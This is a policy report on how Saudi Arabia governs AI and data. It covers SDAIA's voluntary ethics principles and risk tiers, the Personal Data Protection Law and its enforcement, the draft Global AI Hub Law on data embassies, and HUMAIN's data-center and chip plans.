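# Saudi Arabia's AI governance under SDAIA and its promotion-first stance

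## SDAIA and its voluntary AI rules, 2019 to 2024

Saudi Arabia governs artificial intelligence mainly through the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which King Salman created by royal order in August 2019. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board. SDAIA leads the national AI strategy, runs large government data systems and writes guidance for others who build or use AI in the kingdom. The AI principles and guidelines it issued up to the end of 2024 were soft law, which states what the government expects but carries no penalties of its own. Some observers call the Saudi approach "promotion-first", a term the government does not use, meaning that officials treat AI rules chiefly as a way to increase investment and adoption.

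Three agencies work under SDAIA. The National Data Management Office sets rules for handling data, and the National Information Center runs shared government databases and digital services. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence carries out research, promotes AI and advises the government, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service.

In October 2020 SDAIA launched a National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence as part of Vision 2030, the government's program to reduce the economy's dependence on oil. The strategy set four headline targets for 2030: a place among the world's top 15 AI nations, about $20 billion of investment, 20,000 data and AI specialists, and 300 startups. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) lists education, healthcare, energy and transportation among the main sectors for this investment. All four targets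 measure growth, as expected in an economic strategy, but this matters because SDAIA is responsible for meeting them and also writes the rules.

### One body, several jobs

The cabinet set out SDAIA's powers in Resolution 292 of December 2019. Under the resolution's fourth article, SDAIA regulates the data and AI sectors by writing policies, standards and controls, circulating them to government and private bodies, and following up on compliance. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, describes the whole mandate as regulation, development, oversight and coordination across sectors.

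Putting these jobs together has practical advantages. People who understand both AI systems and regulation are scarce, and a single authority can pool them. Companies have one place to go with questions. The officials who write AI guidance can also keep it consistent with the rules on personal data and on classified government data, since SDAIA is responsible for those too.

The main objection is that SDAIA has a conflict of interest. If it writes a strict rule that slows adoption, it makes its own targets harder to reach. It also builds AI systems. Albous and colleagues cite Estishraf, a platform SDAIA created to inform government decisions with government data. SDAIA's ethics guidance covers public bodies, so SDAIA is supposed to measure its own conduct, and the guidance assigns no outside body to check it. Albous and colleagues do not call this a conflict of interest, but they call for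 stronger accountability in Saudi AI governance and more involvement of startups, researchers and civil society.

If SDAIA only publishes advice, being too lenient may change little, but it would matter more if SDAIA could investigate companies or stop them from releasing a product.

### The AI Ethics Principles

SDAIA's main AI document from this period is its AI Ethics Principles. SDAIA announced a consultation on a draft on August 17, 2022, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* notice, and published the final text in September 2023.

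Sources disagree about whether the final text is the first or second version. Legalcommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* treats it as the second, while Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* guide and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) treat it as the first. The Arabic original, SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), has "first version" on its cover. The label "2.0" comes from counting the 2022 consultation draft as version 1.0.

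SDAIA lists five aims for the Principles. The first is to support the kingdom's AI strategies, encourage research and innovation, and strengthen economic growth. The third is to limit the harm that AI models may do. The order is weak evidence of SDAIA's priorities, but the agency plainly saw no tension between ethics guidance and growth.

The Principles apply to every public, private and nonprofit body, and every individual, that develops or adopts AI-based products. Some English summaries, such as Lexis Middle East's *Saudi Arabia* (2023) notice, also include people who are only affected by AI, although it is hard to see what duties they could have.

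The seven principles are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability. SDAIA applies them to four stages of a system's life: planning and design, data preparation, building and testing, and deployment and monitoring. Much of the result is general, but some of the demands are specific:

- **Fairness:** Developers should leave sensitive attributes out of a model's inputs or justify including them.
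- **Privacy and security:** A system that profiles individuals or groups needs approval from the organization's chief data officer, or a basis in a code of conduct from the sector's regulator.
- **Humanity:** Designers should respect human rights and Saudi cultural values, and should not build systems that deceive or manipulate people.
- **Social and environmental benefit:** The organization running a system should keep assessing its social, cultural, economic and environmental effects after launch.
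- **Reliability and safety:** Humans must oversee systems that make irreversible decisions or decisions about preserving life. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- **Transparency and explainability:** People affected by a decision should be able to ask the system's developer or operator to explain it.
- **Accountability:** The people who design, build and run a system bear ethical responsibility for it, and others must be able to identify and contact them.

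An organization that adopts the rules has four roles to fill. Its head, or the officer in charge of data management, approves an AI ethics plan and an annual ethics report. A compliance officer leads the strategy for the ethics work, an AI officer leads the work day to day, and an AI system assessor audits the systems. The head can refer to SDAIA any problems that the organization cannot solve.

SDAIA also sorts AI systems into four risk tiers, with duties that grow from one to the next.

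| Risk tier | SDAIA's description or examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Spam filters | No restrictions; SDAIA recommends following the Principles |
| Limited | Technical programs related to function, development and performance | Follow the Principles |
| High | Systems that pose high risks to basic human rights | Undergo assessments before and after a conformity check; follow the Principles and relevant law |
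| Unacceptable | Social scoring, exploitation of children, distortion of behavior likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Not permitted |

For the high-risk tier, SDAIA gave little detail on the conformity check, which tests whether a system meets set requirements. It did not specify in this tier who should carry out the assessments or which standard they should use. Nor did it list the uses that count as high-risk, so organizations have to classify their own systems with little help. In the top tier, SDAIA rules systems out but then adds that they must follow the Principles and relevant law, which reads like a sentence carried over from the previous tier. Its examples of unacceptable risk omit mass surveillance, even though SDAIA says elsewhere in the same document that AI should not serve that purpose.

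The final version added the tiers, as Lexis Middle East reported in 2023, along with optional registration and badges for organizations that follow the Principles. SDAIA also removed a waiver in the 2022 draft that let an organization build a system that broke the rules if it showed that the system would maintain public health, protect lives or protect the kingdom's vital interests. GCC BDI, in *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, takes the removal as a sign that SDAIA considers ethics fundamental to every AI project. That may be right, since "vital interests" could have covered a great deal of government work. But the guidance is voluntary, so government agencies lose little without the waiver.

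### Are the Principles binding?

SDAIA wrote much of the text in mandatory terms. It defines the organizations covered as those that "must" comply and uses similar wording for high-risk systems. GCC BDI notes that the scope seems obligatory in some places and optional in others. Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia* guide describes SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority under the Principles, and treats appointing people to the ethics roles as a requirement.

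JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* gives the opposite answer, that compliance is not mandatory because the Principles lack the force of law. The tracker wrongly treats the 2023 text as a draft, but its conclusion fits SDAIA's chapter on compliance. Registration is optional. SDAIA measures registered organizations' compliance, helps them assess themselves and accepts optional reports. Those that do well can earn a badge. The chapter provides for no fines, licenses or compulsory inspections, so an organization that ignores the Principles loses at most the chance of a badge.

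Although voluntary, the Principles can still have effects. SDAIA can work with government bodies to apply them in the sectors those bodies supervise, and a sector regulator with its own powers could turn parts of them into binding conditions. Buyers can do the same through contracts. SDAIA tells organizations to check an outside supplier's ethics practices and documentation before purchase, and its checklist marks which questions bind third parties. The Principles also refer repeatedly to the Personal Data Protection Law, which carries penalties. SDAIA could replace the voluntary text with a binding one, because the royal order, as JD Supra notes, gives it power to make AI regulations and monitor compliance.

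### Comparison with the EU and the United States

The Saudi tiers closely resemble those of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 after three years of drafting. Both range from minimal risk to prohibited uses such as social scoring. Both the Saudi rules and the European Commission's explanations of the Act use spam filters as an example of minimal risk.

The legal consequences are very different. EU legislators listed high-risk uses in the Act, attached specific duties to them and backed the prohibitions with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Albous and colleagues find the Gulf states' approach less prescriptive and more focused on innovation. They also note that Gulf governments state some principles more broadly than the EU does. Human oversight, for example, is a general expectation for all AI in the Gulf documents,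 but mainly a duty for high-risk systems in the EU. SDAIA's voluntary rules therefore cover more systems than EU law does, but SDAIA has less power to compel compliance.

The United States had no general federal AI statute in these years, and federal agencies relied largely on existing law, reports and voluntary guidelines. SDAIA also borrowed from this approach. Its suggested standards include the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which SDAIA still marked as in progress in September 2023, eight months after the institute had finished it. The Saudi Principles are closer in legal force to such a framework than to the AI Act. But US policymakers generally preferred few AI-specific rules, whereas SDAIA wrote detailed, optional ones for the whole economy. SDAIA's 2026 draft policy uses a different set of tiers, which Access Partnership lists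 as critical, high, limited and low.

### Generative AI and deepfakes

SDAIA took the same approach to generative AI. It published guidelines for government on January 10, 2024, and guidelines for the public the next day, according to DataGuidance. Arab News's *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI* (2024) presented them as a way to help agencies, companies and individuals keep up with a fast-moving technology.

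The government guidelines are for employees who handle government data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that they prohibit the use of restricted data and require compliance with the state's data classification rules and human review of all outputs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*, they also cover the use of generative AI in critical decisions and give each agency's data office a role in legal and ethical oversight. The OECD's database of AI policies lists SDAIA's 2021 Data Classification Regulations as binding, so an official who pastes secret material into a chatbot may violate those regulations, whether or not the AI guidelines are binding too.

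SDAIA's public guidelines on generative AI cover both developers and users. The 2025 edition, *مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي للعموم*, advises organizations to stop staff from entering classified data into external tools. Under the guidelines, users are responsible for checking the systems' output, and developers should build in an option for human oversight. SDAIA also wants all generative AI systems to put identifiable watermarks in their output, and wants people to know when a message or other content comes from AI. It suggests methods for each medium, such as altered echoes in audio and unusual combinations of words or characters in text.

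Some of the other requests would be burdensome if they were law. SDAIA asks providers of computing power for generative AI to verify customers' identities, for example by requesting passport details. It asks developers to license any intellectual property in their training data, which would rule out indiscriminate scraping of the web. It also asks scientists not to openly release models that could threaten safety, such as some used for protein synthesis, without first checking who wants them and why. A government concerned only with adoption would have had little reason to make these requests. But SDAIA opens the document by saying its work on generative AI aims to encourage investment as well as responsible use, and CMS classes the guidelines as non-binding.

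SDAIA later added guidelines on deepfakes, which it defines as hyper-realistic synthetic media made with deep learning. According to Arab News's *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* (2026), the original document dates from May 2025 and is subtitled "Mitigating Risks While Fostering Innovation". CMS describes it as a framework for the ethical development, creation and distribution of deepfakes.

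### How researchers classify the Saudi approach

Albous and colleagues place Saudi Arabia in a regional pattern they call "soft regulation", in which governments rely on national strategies and ethical principles rather than binding AI rules. They analyzed the AI strategies that the six Gulf Cooperation Council members published between 2018 and 2024, along with related laws, policy statements and media reports up to January 2025. They coded the texts against a fixed list of themes, and agreement between two coders was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

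They think this approach helps governments move quickly but risks "ethicswashing", meaning lofty ethical commitments without strong enforcement. They rank Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as emerging leaders in involving industry and universities, but find that civil society has a limited role across the region.

The researchers acknowledge that documents are better evidence of what governments intend than of what they do. The results also depend on which documents they chose. Their count of ethical principles found neither human oversight nor robustness and safety in the Saudi strategy, but SDAIA covers both at length in the 2023 Principles. A reader who relied on the strategy alone would underestimate how much Saudi officials had written about risk. The "soft regulation" label still applies, because it depends on whether the AI rules were enforceable, and adding the Principles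 to the count does not change that.

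## The data protection law and its enforcement

SDAIA's AI rules were voluntary, but the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which SDAIA enforces, is binding. The law applies to anyone who trains or runs an AI system on information about identifiable people in the kingdom, although it does not mention artificial intelligence. Private companies that break it risk fines.

### From enactment to enforcement

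The king issued the law by Royal Decree M/19 on September 16, 2021, and the official gazette published it on September 24. Baker McKenzie expected it to take effect on March 23, 2022, with a further year for companies to comply. Instead, the government in effect suspended it, according to O'Connell's *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law*. SDAIA consulted on changes in late 2022, and Royal Decree M/148 of March 27, 2023 amended the law before anyone had to comply with it. Akin Gump's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Approves Amendments to Personal Data Protection Law* counts 27 amendments.

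Sources disagree on the date of the second decree. The National Society for Human Rights' Arabic edition of the law gives 5/9/1444 in the Islamic calendar, the fifth of Ramadan, which is March 27, 2023. A circular from the Saudi central bank, SAMA, reverses the day and month, which would put the decree in late 2022.

The official English text is the *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), published by the Ministry of Investment (MISA). Under its final article, the law took effect on September 14, 2023, 720 days after publication. Companies then had a year to comply, so full enforcement began on September 14, 2024.

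### What the amendments eased

The amendments mostly loosened the rules for companies. Dentons Global Advisors-ASG's *Changes to Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) describes Article 29, on sending data abroad, as arguably the most important provision for organizations that work in or with the kingdom. The 2021 version required the controller, the company or agency in charge of the data, to get the regulator's approval for a transfer. Violating the article carried a penalty of up to a year in prison. The 2023 version dropped both the approval requirement and the prison term. It also lets a controller send data abroad to carry out an obligation to which the person concerned is a party, such as a contract.

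This mattered to foreign cloud companies because ordinary use of their services can involve a transfer. A large provider may keep backups in several countries and have engineers around the world maintaining its systems. If Saudi customers had needed approval first, some might have kept their data on local servers. DataGuidance noted that the kingdom's rules on keeping data in the country had drawn more attention as organizations sped up their move to very large public clouds.

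A transfer abroad must still meet three conditions: it must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, the destination must protect the data at least as well as Saudi law does, and the controller must send no more data than it needs. SDAIA's regulations can waive the last two conditions but not the first, which applies except in emergencies such as a threat to someone's life. SDAIA reissued its detailed transfer regulation on September 1, 2024, according to PwC's *Summary of the Data Transfer Regulations*, less than two weeks before full enforcement began. It also published standard contract clauses for transfers and guidelines on binding common rules, according to CMS's *New SDAIA rules and guidelines published*.

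The amendments also gave companies more scope to collect data from third parties and to use it for purposes other than the original one, according to Baker McKenzie's *New amendments have been introduced to the Personal Data Protection Law*. Simmons & Simmons' *10 things to note from the changes* says Saudi lawmakers have long recognized that privacy rules need to help the economy grow. "Promotion-first" describes these changes fairly well, although the government kept its power to block transfers on security grounds.

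### How the law applies to AI

Consent is the normal basis for using personal data. A controller can do without it in four main cases:

- The use serves the person's actual interests, and contacting them is impossible or difficult.
- Another law requires the use, or it carries out an agreement with the person.
- The controller is a public body that needs the data for security or judicial purposes.
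- The controller has a legitimate interest that does not prejudice the person's rights, and the data is not sensitive.

The last case will often be the most useful to an AI developer, since few companies can go back to every customer for permission. But it does not cover sensitive data, which includes health and genetic data, biometric data that identifies a person, criminal records, and anything that reveals ethnic origin or religious or political belief. A company that asks for consent cannot make it a condition of a service unless the service directly relates to that use of the data.

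Article 10 also limits the use of data to train models. A controller may use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data, unless an exception such as consent or legitimate interest applies. A company that collected addresses to deliver parcels therefore cannot assume that it may also train a model on them.

Article 10 also makes an exception for publicly available data, but Article 6 does not list public availability among the exceptions to consent. Developers who scrape the web would probably still need another legal basis, and they could not rely on legitimate interest for posts that reveal someone's religion or politics. This reading is open to argument, because Article 5 waives consent more loosely in "the cases stated in this Law".

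People have the right to know why a controller is collecting their data and on what legal basis. They can see the data, obtain a copy, correct it, and ask the controller to destroy it when it is no longer needed. They can also withdraw consent at any time. Article 4, which lists most of these rights, contains no right to challenge an automated decision or have it explained. SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles go further on explanations, but they are voluntary.

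The law also covers any use of Saudi residents' data by anyone abroad, including companies with no Saudi office. EU law generally covers outside companies only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior, so King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers Under Saudi Arabia's Data Protection Law* describes the Saudi law as broader. SMEX (2022), a digital rights group, points out that the Saudi law also protects data about the dead, unlike data protection laws elsewhere.

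### An example: a customer-service model hosted abroad

Suppose a Singaporean retailer sells clothes to customers in Saudi Arabia and keeps their orders and chat transcripts on servers in Riyadh. It wants to train a customer-service chatbot on these records and host it in Singapore with a cloud company. The retailer is the controller, and the cloud company is a processor, which handles the data on the retailer's behalf.

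The retailer's duties start when it collects the records. It needs a privacy policy, and must tell customers the legal basis, the purpose, who will receive the data and whether the data will leave the kingdom. If it never told customers it would train a model on their data, it has to decide whether it can still use its old records. Its contract with a customer covers answering a question about an order but probably not training a model on the answer, so it would have to rely on consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis. If a customer explained in a chat that she needed a loose dress after surgery, the transcript contains health data, and the retailer must remove that part or get her consent.

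Before training, the retailer must cut the data down to what it needs and take steps to check its accuracy. The law also calls for an impact assessment and records of how the retailer uses the data, with details in the regulations. If the retailer removes everything that could identify a customer, the cleaned data no longer counts as personal data and these duties no longer apply to it. Free text is hard to clean this thoroughly because people mention names, streets and family members in passing.

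To meet the transfer conditions, the retailer then needs a permitted purpose as well as the three safeguards. If SDAIA has not found that Singapore protects data well enough, the retailer would have to qualify for an exemption, and SDAIA's standard contract clauses are one tool for doing so. The retailer must also choose a cloud company that can guarantee compliance and keep checking that the company complies. Hosting the model in Riyadh would avoid much of this work, so the transfer rules give companies a reason to use Saudi data centers.

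Once the chatbot is running, the retailer must report a data breach to SDAIA within 72 hours of learning of it, and must tell customers if the breach could harm them. It must also respond when customers ask to see their data or have it corrected or destroyed. The retailer can easily destroy a transcript, but a model trained on it may have memorized a customer's phone number. The law defines personal data as identifying data in any form, so a model that can repeat the number may well contain personal data. The law gives no technical test for whether a model does, and the retailer might have to retrain the model or filter its output.

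### Penalties and cases

For most violations, a company faces a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals, about $1.3 million, which can double for a repeat violation. Anyone who discloses sensitive data to cause harm or for personal benefit faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 3 million riyals, or both. Victims can also sue for compensation. The fixed cap is small for a global technology company, whereas EU privacy fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

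Committees within SDAIA decide most cases. They were hearing complaints by April 2025, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Specialized Committees Consider Personal Data Protection Law Violations in Saudi Arabia*. In January 2026 SDAIA announced that the committees had issued 48 decisions confirming violations in "the past year", according to the statement carried by Okaz, a Saudi newspaper. That means 2025 alone, and Alsubaie reads it the same way in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, though some accounts treat 48 as the total for 2024 and 2025.

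The 48 decisions concerned unlawful collection and use of data, disclosure without legal justification, weak security, and marketing messages sent without consent. On June 29, 2026, SDAIA announced more penalties, including fines and warnings, but did not say how many. Okaz reported that these violations included failing to report breaches within 72 hours and failing to appoint a data protection officer where the law required one.

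Neither statement names an offender, gives the size of a fine or mentions AI, though an AI system may have played a part in some of these cases, for example by sending marketing messages. Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) reports that organizations in several sectors are receiving formal notifications, investigations and indictments. So SDAIA penalizes companies for routine privacy violations, although outsiders cannot tell how severely. There is no public evidence yet that it has used the law to stop or change an AI system.

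### Certifiers, auditors and new drafts

In February 2026, SDAIA also issued rules for licensing private firms to certify or audit controllers and processors. A certificate would serve as formal evidence that an organization's practices comply with the law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules governing the issuance of accreditation*, applicants can be based inside or outside the kingdom. They must join a national register and disclose earlier complaints or violations.

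The rules left the detailed standards for later, as Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Issues Rules Governing Personal Data Protection Licensing, Accreditation* explained. SDAIA put these out for comment in three drafts, all with a deadline of August 6, 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), by an advisory firm, summarizes them:

| Draft | Who it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
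| Accreditation certificates | Controllers and processors | Place on the national register, documented controls, data protection officer, evaluation by a licensed certifier |
| Licenses for certifiers | Firms that issue certificates | Local establishment, accreditation, capital and staffing |
| Licenses for auditors | Firms that audit or inspect data processing | Storage of data in the kingdom, continuing self-assessment |

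SDAIA does not appear to have published final versions of the drafts by early December 2026. If it adopts the drafts, a foreign AI company could use a certificate to reassure Saudi customers, but would have to pay a firm established in Saudi Arabia to assess it.

SDAIA is also revising the regulations under the law. It consulted on amendments in April 2025 and again from October 6 to November 5, 2026. The latest draft would require companies to keep evidence of consent to marketing and, when someone withdraws consent, to destroy the data produced by the marketing, according to *Saudi PDPL Marketing Consent in 2026* (2026), a guide from the software company iFynx. That could affect systems that predict what customers will buy, because their predictions may be among the data to be destroyed. The amendments were still a draft on November 23.

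In October SDAIA also opened a two-month registration period for private firms that want to test new products using personal data under its supervision. Officials present privacy and growth as compatible. Arab News' *AI watchdog building a national framework to protect personal data* (2026) links SDAIA's data protection work to both individuals' rights and Vision 2030's goal of a data-driven economy.

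### State access and the regulator's independence

The law gives public bodies much more freedom than companies. Public bodies can use data without consent for security or judicial purposes, and can collect it from third parties or reuse it whenever the public interest requires. Companies may give data to a public body that requests it on similar grounds. None of these provisions requires a court order. A controller must refuse to show people their own data if disclosure would harm the kingdom's reputation or conflict with its interests.

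Public bodies such as ministries are also exempt from fines, although the official English text obscures this. In English, Article 36 applies to persons with a "special natural or legal capacity", but the Arabic word translated as "special" also means "private", and the same translators render it as "private" in the definition of a controller. SDAIA's committees can therefore fine only private parties, such as shops and banks.

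SDAIA is also not independent of the state bodies it supervises. Its National Information Center runs national data infrastructure. SDAIA's president appoints the committees that judge violations, sets their rules and pay, and approves their decisions personally or through a delegate. The 2021 plan allowed SDAIA to pass its role to the National Data Management Office after two years, but that office is also part of SDAIA. Albous and colleagues' call for stronger accountability seems especially apt here.

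The government can defend itself in part by citing the law, which treats public bodies as controllers with most of the same duties as companies. They must discipline employees who break the rules, and an official who leaks sensitive data for personal gain can go to prison. Anyone penalized by a committee can appeal to a court. Security exemptions are also common elsewhere. EU law permits them and lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine public bodies.

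Unlike EU law, the Saudi law doesn't require the data protection regulator to be independent of the government it oversees. A Saudi resident who thinks the National Information Center has misused their records can sue for compensation, but a complaint to the regulator would go to the center's parent body.

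## The draft Global AI Hub Law and the launch of HUMAIN

The Saudi government proposed the Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 to bring foreign data into the country, whereas the PDPL limits how personal data leaves it. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecoms, cloud services and data centers, took comments on the draft from April 14 to May 14. The draft covers data hosting and sets no rules for AI systems. O'Connell notes in *KSA* that the term "AI" appears only in the title.

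The draft Global AI Hub Law would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centers under another country's law. In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN, a company that builds data centers and needs customers for them. Officials argue that clear rules attract this kind of investment. HUMAIN has signed customers while the law has remained a draft, so its record helps to test that argument.

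### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that holds data governed by another country's law. Estonia pioneered the idea after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to store critical state data there under Estonian jurisdiction, so the government could keep working even if it lost control of its own territory. Monaco made a similar arrangement in 2021, according to *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026).

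Saudi Arabia wants to host foreign data, unlike Estonia, which wanted to protect its own. Nighat calls such hosts "sovereignty-sellers". The Saudi draft would be the first comprehensive framework among G20 countries, though Bahrain, which is not a G20 member, passed a data embassy law with a similar aim in 2018.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is a limited precedent for the Saudi draft. Both Estonia and Luxembourg are EU members, so their agreement is backed by shared law, and the data belonged to the Estonian government. The Saudi draft would also cover commercial clouds with customers from many countries.

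### Three types of hub

The draft calls each of these facilities a hub, which can be a whole data center in Saudi Arabia or a separated part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) set out the main differences between the three types:

| Hub | Who uses it | Agreement needed | Whose law governs |
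|---|---|---|---|
| Private | One foreign government, for its own data and services | Bilateral agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia | The foreign government's |
| Extended | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | Bilateral agreement, plus one between the operator and the Saudi authority | That of the country in the bilateral agreement |
| Virtual | Customers of a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state; a bilateral agreement is not necessarily required | That of the approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |

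Private hubs would get the strongest protection. Their staff, premises, communications and data would have immunities similar to those of an embassy, and the bilateral agreement would set the details. Saudi authorities could enter only in emergencies such as a fire. The draft suggests that extended hubs could have similar privileges, but CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes the wording as unclear. Al Tamimi & Company adds that an operator remains subject to Saudi law for its activities outside the hub, unless it has a specific exemption.

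Virtual hubs would probably matter most to business, since a cloud customer would not have to wait for two governments to negotiate. They also give Saudi Arabia the most power to intervene. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a clause that lets Saudi authorities act if they reasonably consider that hosting the content could harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. The clause could cover a cyberattack run from a Riyadh server, and an official might also try to apply it to an exiled opposition group's files.

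The draft could affect whose rules apply, although it sets no AI rules of its own. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggests that a hub could let the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act apply to European data in Saudi Arabia.

### An example: a German court order

Suppose a German court is hearing a fraud case and orders the disclosure of records stored in Riyadh.

In a virtual hub, the records might belong to a Munich manufacturer that rents space from a Saudi cloud provider. If Saudi Arabia has approved Germany as a governing state, the court's order to produce the records binds the provider. Saudi authorities would help enforce the order once it was final, although EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom* says this help must stay within Saudi law. The draft gives German courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over the content, so Saudi courts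 would have none, but Saudi authorities could still step in under the harm clause.

In an extended hub, a German cloud company might hold the records for its subscribers. German law would again govern, and Germany would have to make sure the company complied. Lawyers describe the Saudi duty to help enforce foreign orders only for virtual hubs, so any Saudi help here would probably depend on the bilateral agreement. If the company kept copies at an ordinary Saudi office outside the hub, Saudi law would apply to those copies.

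In a private hub, the records would belong to the German government. The court would order a ministry in Berlin to hand them over, and its staff would retrieve them. Saudi courts would have no part in the case, and Saudi police could not enter the hub to search for the records.

### How a hub could lose its status

All three arrangements depend on the Saudi cabinet, formally the Council of Ministers. The cabinet or its delegate could end any agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the foreign state ended. Saudi Arabia abruptly cut relations with Qatar in 2017.

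A virtual hub would keep its legal protection for 120 days after termination, or longer if the notice allowed it. For private and extended hubs, the bilateral agreement would set the period. A company with a few servers could move its data in 120 days, but one running a large AI operation in Riyadh might struggle to find enough computing power elsewhere.

The draft also does not name the "competent authority" that would supervise the hubs, which the cabinet would choose later. This authority would approve foreign states, operators and providers, keep a register and monitor compliance. CMS mentions both CST and SDAIA as candidates.

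### Status in late 2026

The draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. CMS's guide to Saudi AI law reported in May that the government had not enacted it. In July, DGA Group left the draft out of a list of nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, and Nighat still described the law as a draft in late August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation* records no step after May 14, 2025.

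The law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Even if the government published it this month, it would not take effect until early 2027.

### HUMAIN's launch and plans

PIF set up HUMAIN in May 2025 to pursue its AI ambitions. HUMAIN's CEO, Tareq Amin, is a former executive of Aramco, the state oil company. Fortune (2025) describes Amin's goal as a "full stack" AI company, one that controls more than the data centers where models run. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says Aramco now holds 49% of HUMAIN, but other recent reports mention only PIF as its owner.

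HUMAIN made its first large deal in the week that CST's consultation closed. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, agreed to supply 18,000 Grace Blackwell AI chips as the first stage of a five-year plan for several hundred thousand, which together would use up to 500 megawatts (MW) of power. Until then the kingdom had been a small market. An analysis in Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* put planned computing capacity in Riyadh at 125 MW in February 2025, barely 5% of London's forecast size.

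Many more announcements followed. The main ones come from Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025), Fortune, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026):

| Announced | Plan | Size and timetable |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First data centers, in Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW each at first, opening in the second quarter of 2026 |
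| November 2025 | Data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 500 MW |
| November 2025 | Nvidia chips for an "AI Zone" in Riyadh, with Amazon | 150,000 chips |
| November 2025 | Wider Nvidia program in Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 600,000 chips over three years |
| August 2026 | Capacity in the first AI Zone, with Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| October 2026 | Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips, in stages through 2027 |

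Some of these plans may overlap, so adding the figures together could overstate the total. HUMAIN did not say, for example, whether the 84 MW counts toward its earlier targets. Most of that expansion also depends on final agreements.

The newer plans are smaller than the older ones. The first stage of the October expansion uses about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 50 MW planned with AWS would power about 21,000 chips. That is a seventh of the number announced for the AI Zone in 2025, though later stages may add more.

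HUMAIN's other partners include the chipmaker AMD and the network company Cisco (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). In October 2026, the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a very large campus at Neom, the development zone in the northwest (Arab News, 2026, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*).

It is less clear how much of this is running. Official figures put the country's total capacity at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. HUMAIN's share of that is uncertain, although DGA Group reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had adopted a HUMAIN cluster of Nvidia chips. According to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), the company aims for 1.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. The 2030 target is about four times the whole country's capacity in early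 2026.

### American approval for chips

HUMAIN needs US government permission for its most important purchases, advanced AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have restricted exports of these chips to most countries. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the US wanted partners such as Saudi Arabia to build on American technology.

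Analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that the hub law could help the kingdom get restricted chips, since foreign operators would answer to their home countries' laws. The US then eased its chip export policy before Saudi Arabia had passed the law, which may have made the law less urgent.

Export licensing continued after the rule was scrapped. In August 2025 Amin said the company's chip purchases depended on "the approval of the US government", according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). That November the US Commerce Department authorized HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. This was nearly twice the first Nvidia order, but about 6% of the 600,000 chips in HUMAIN's wider program.

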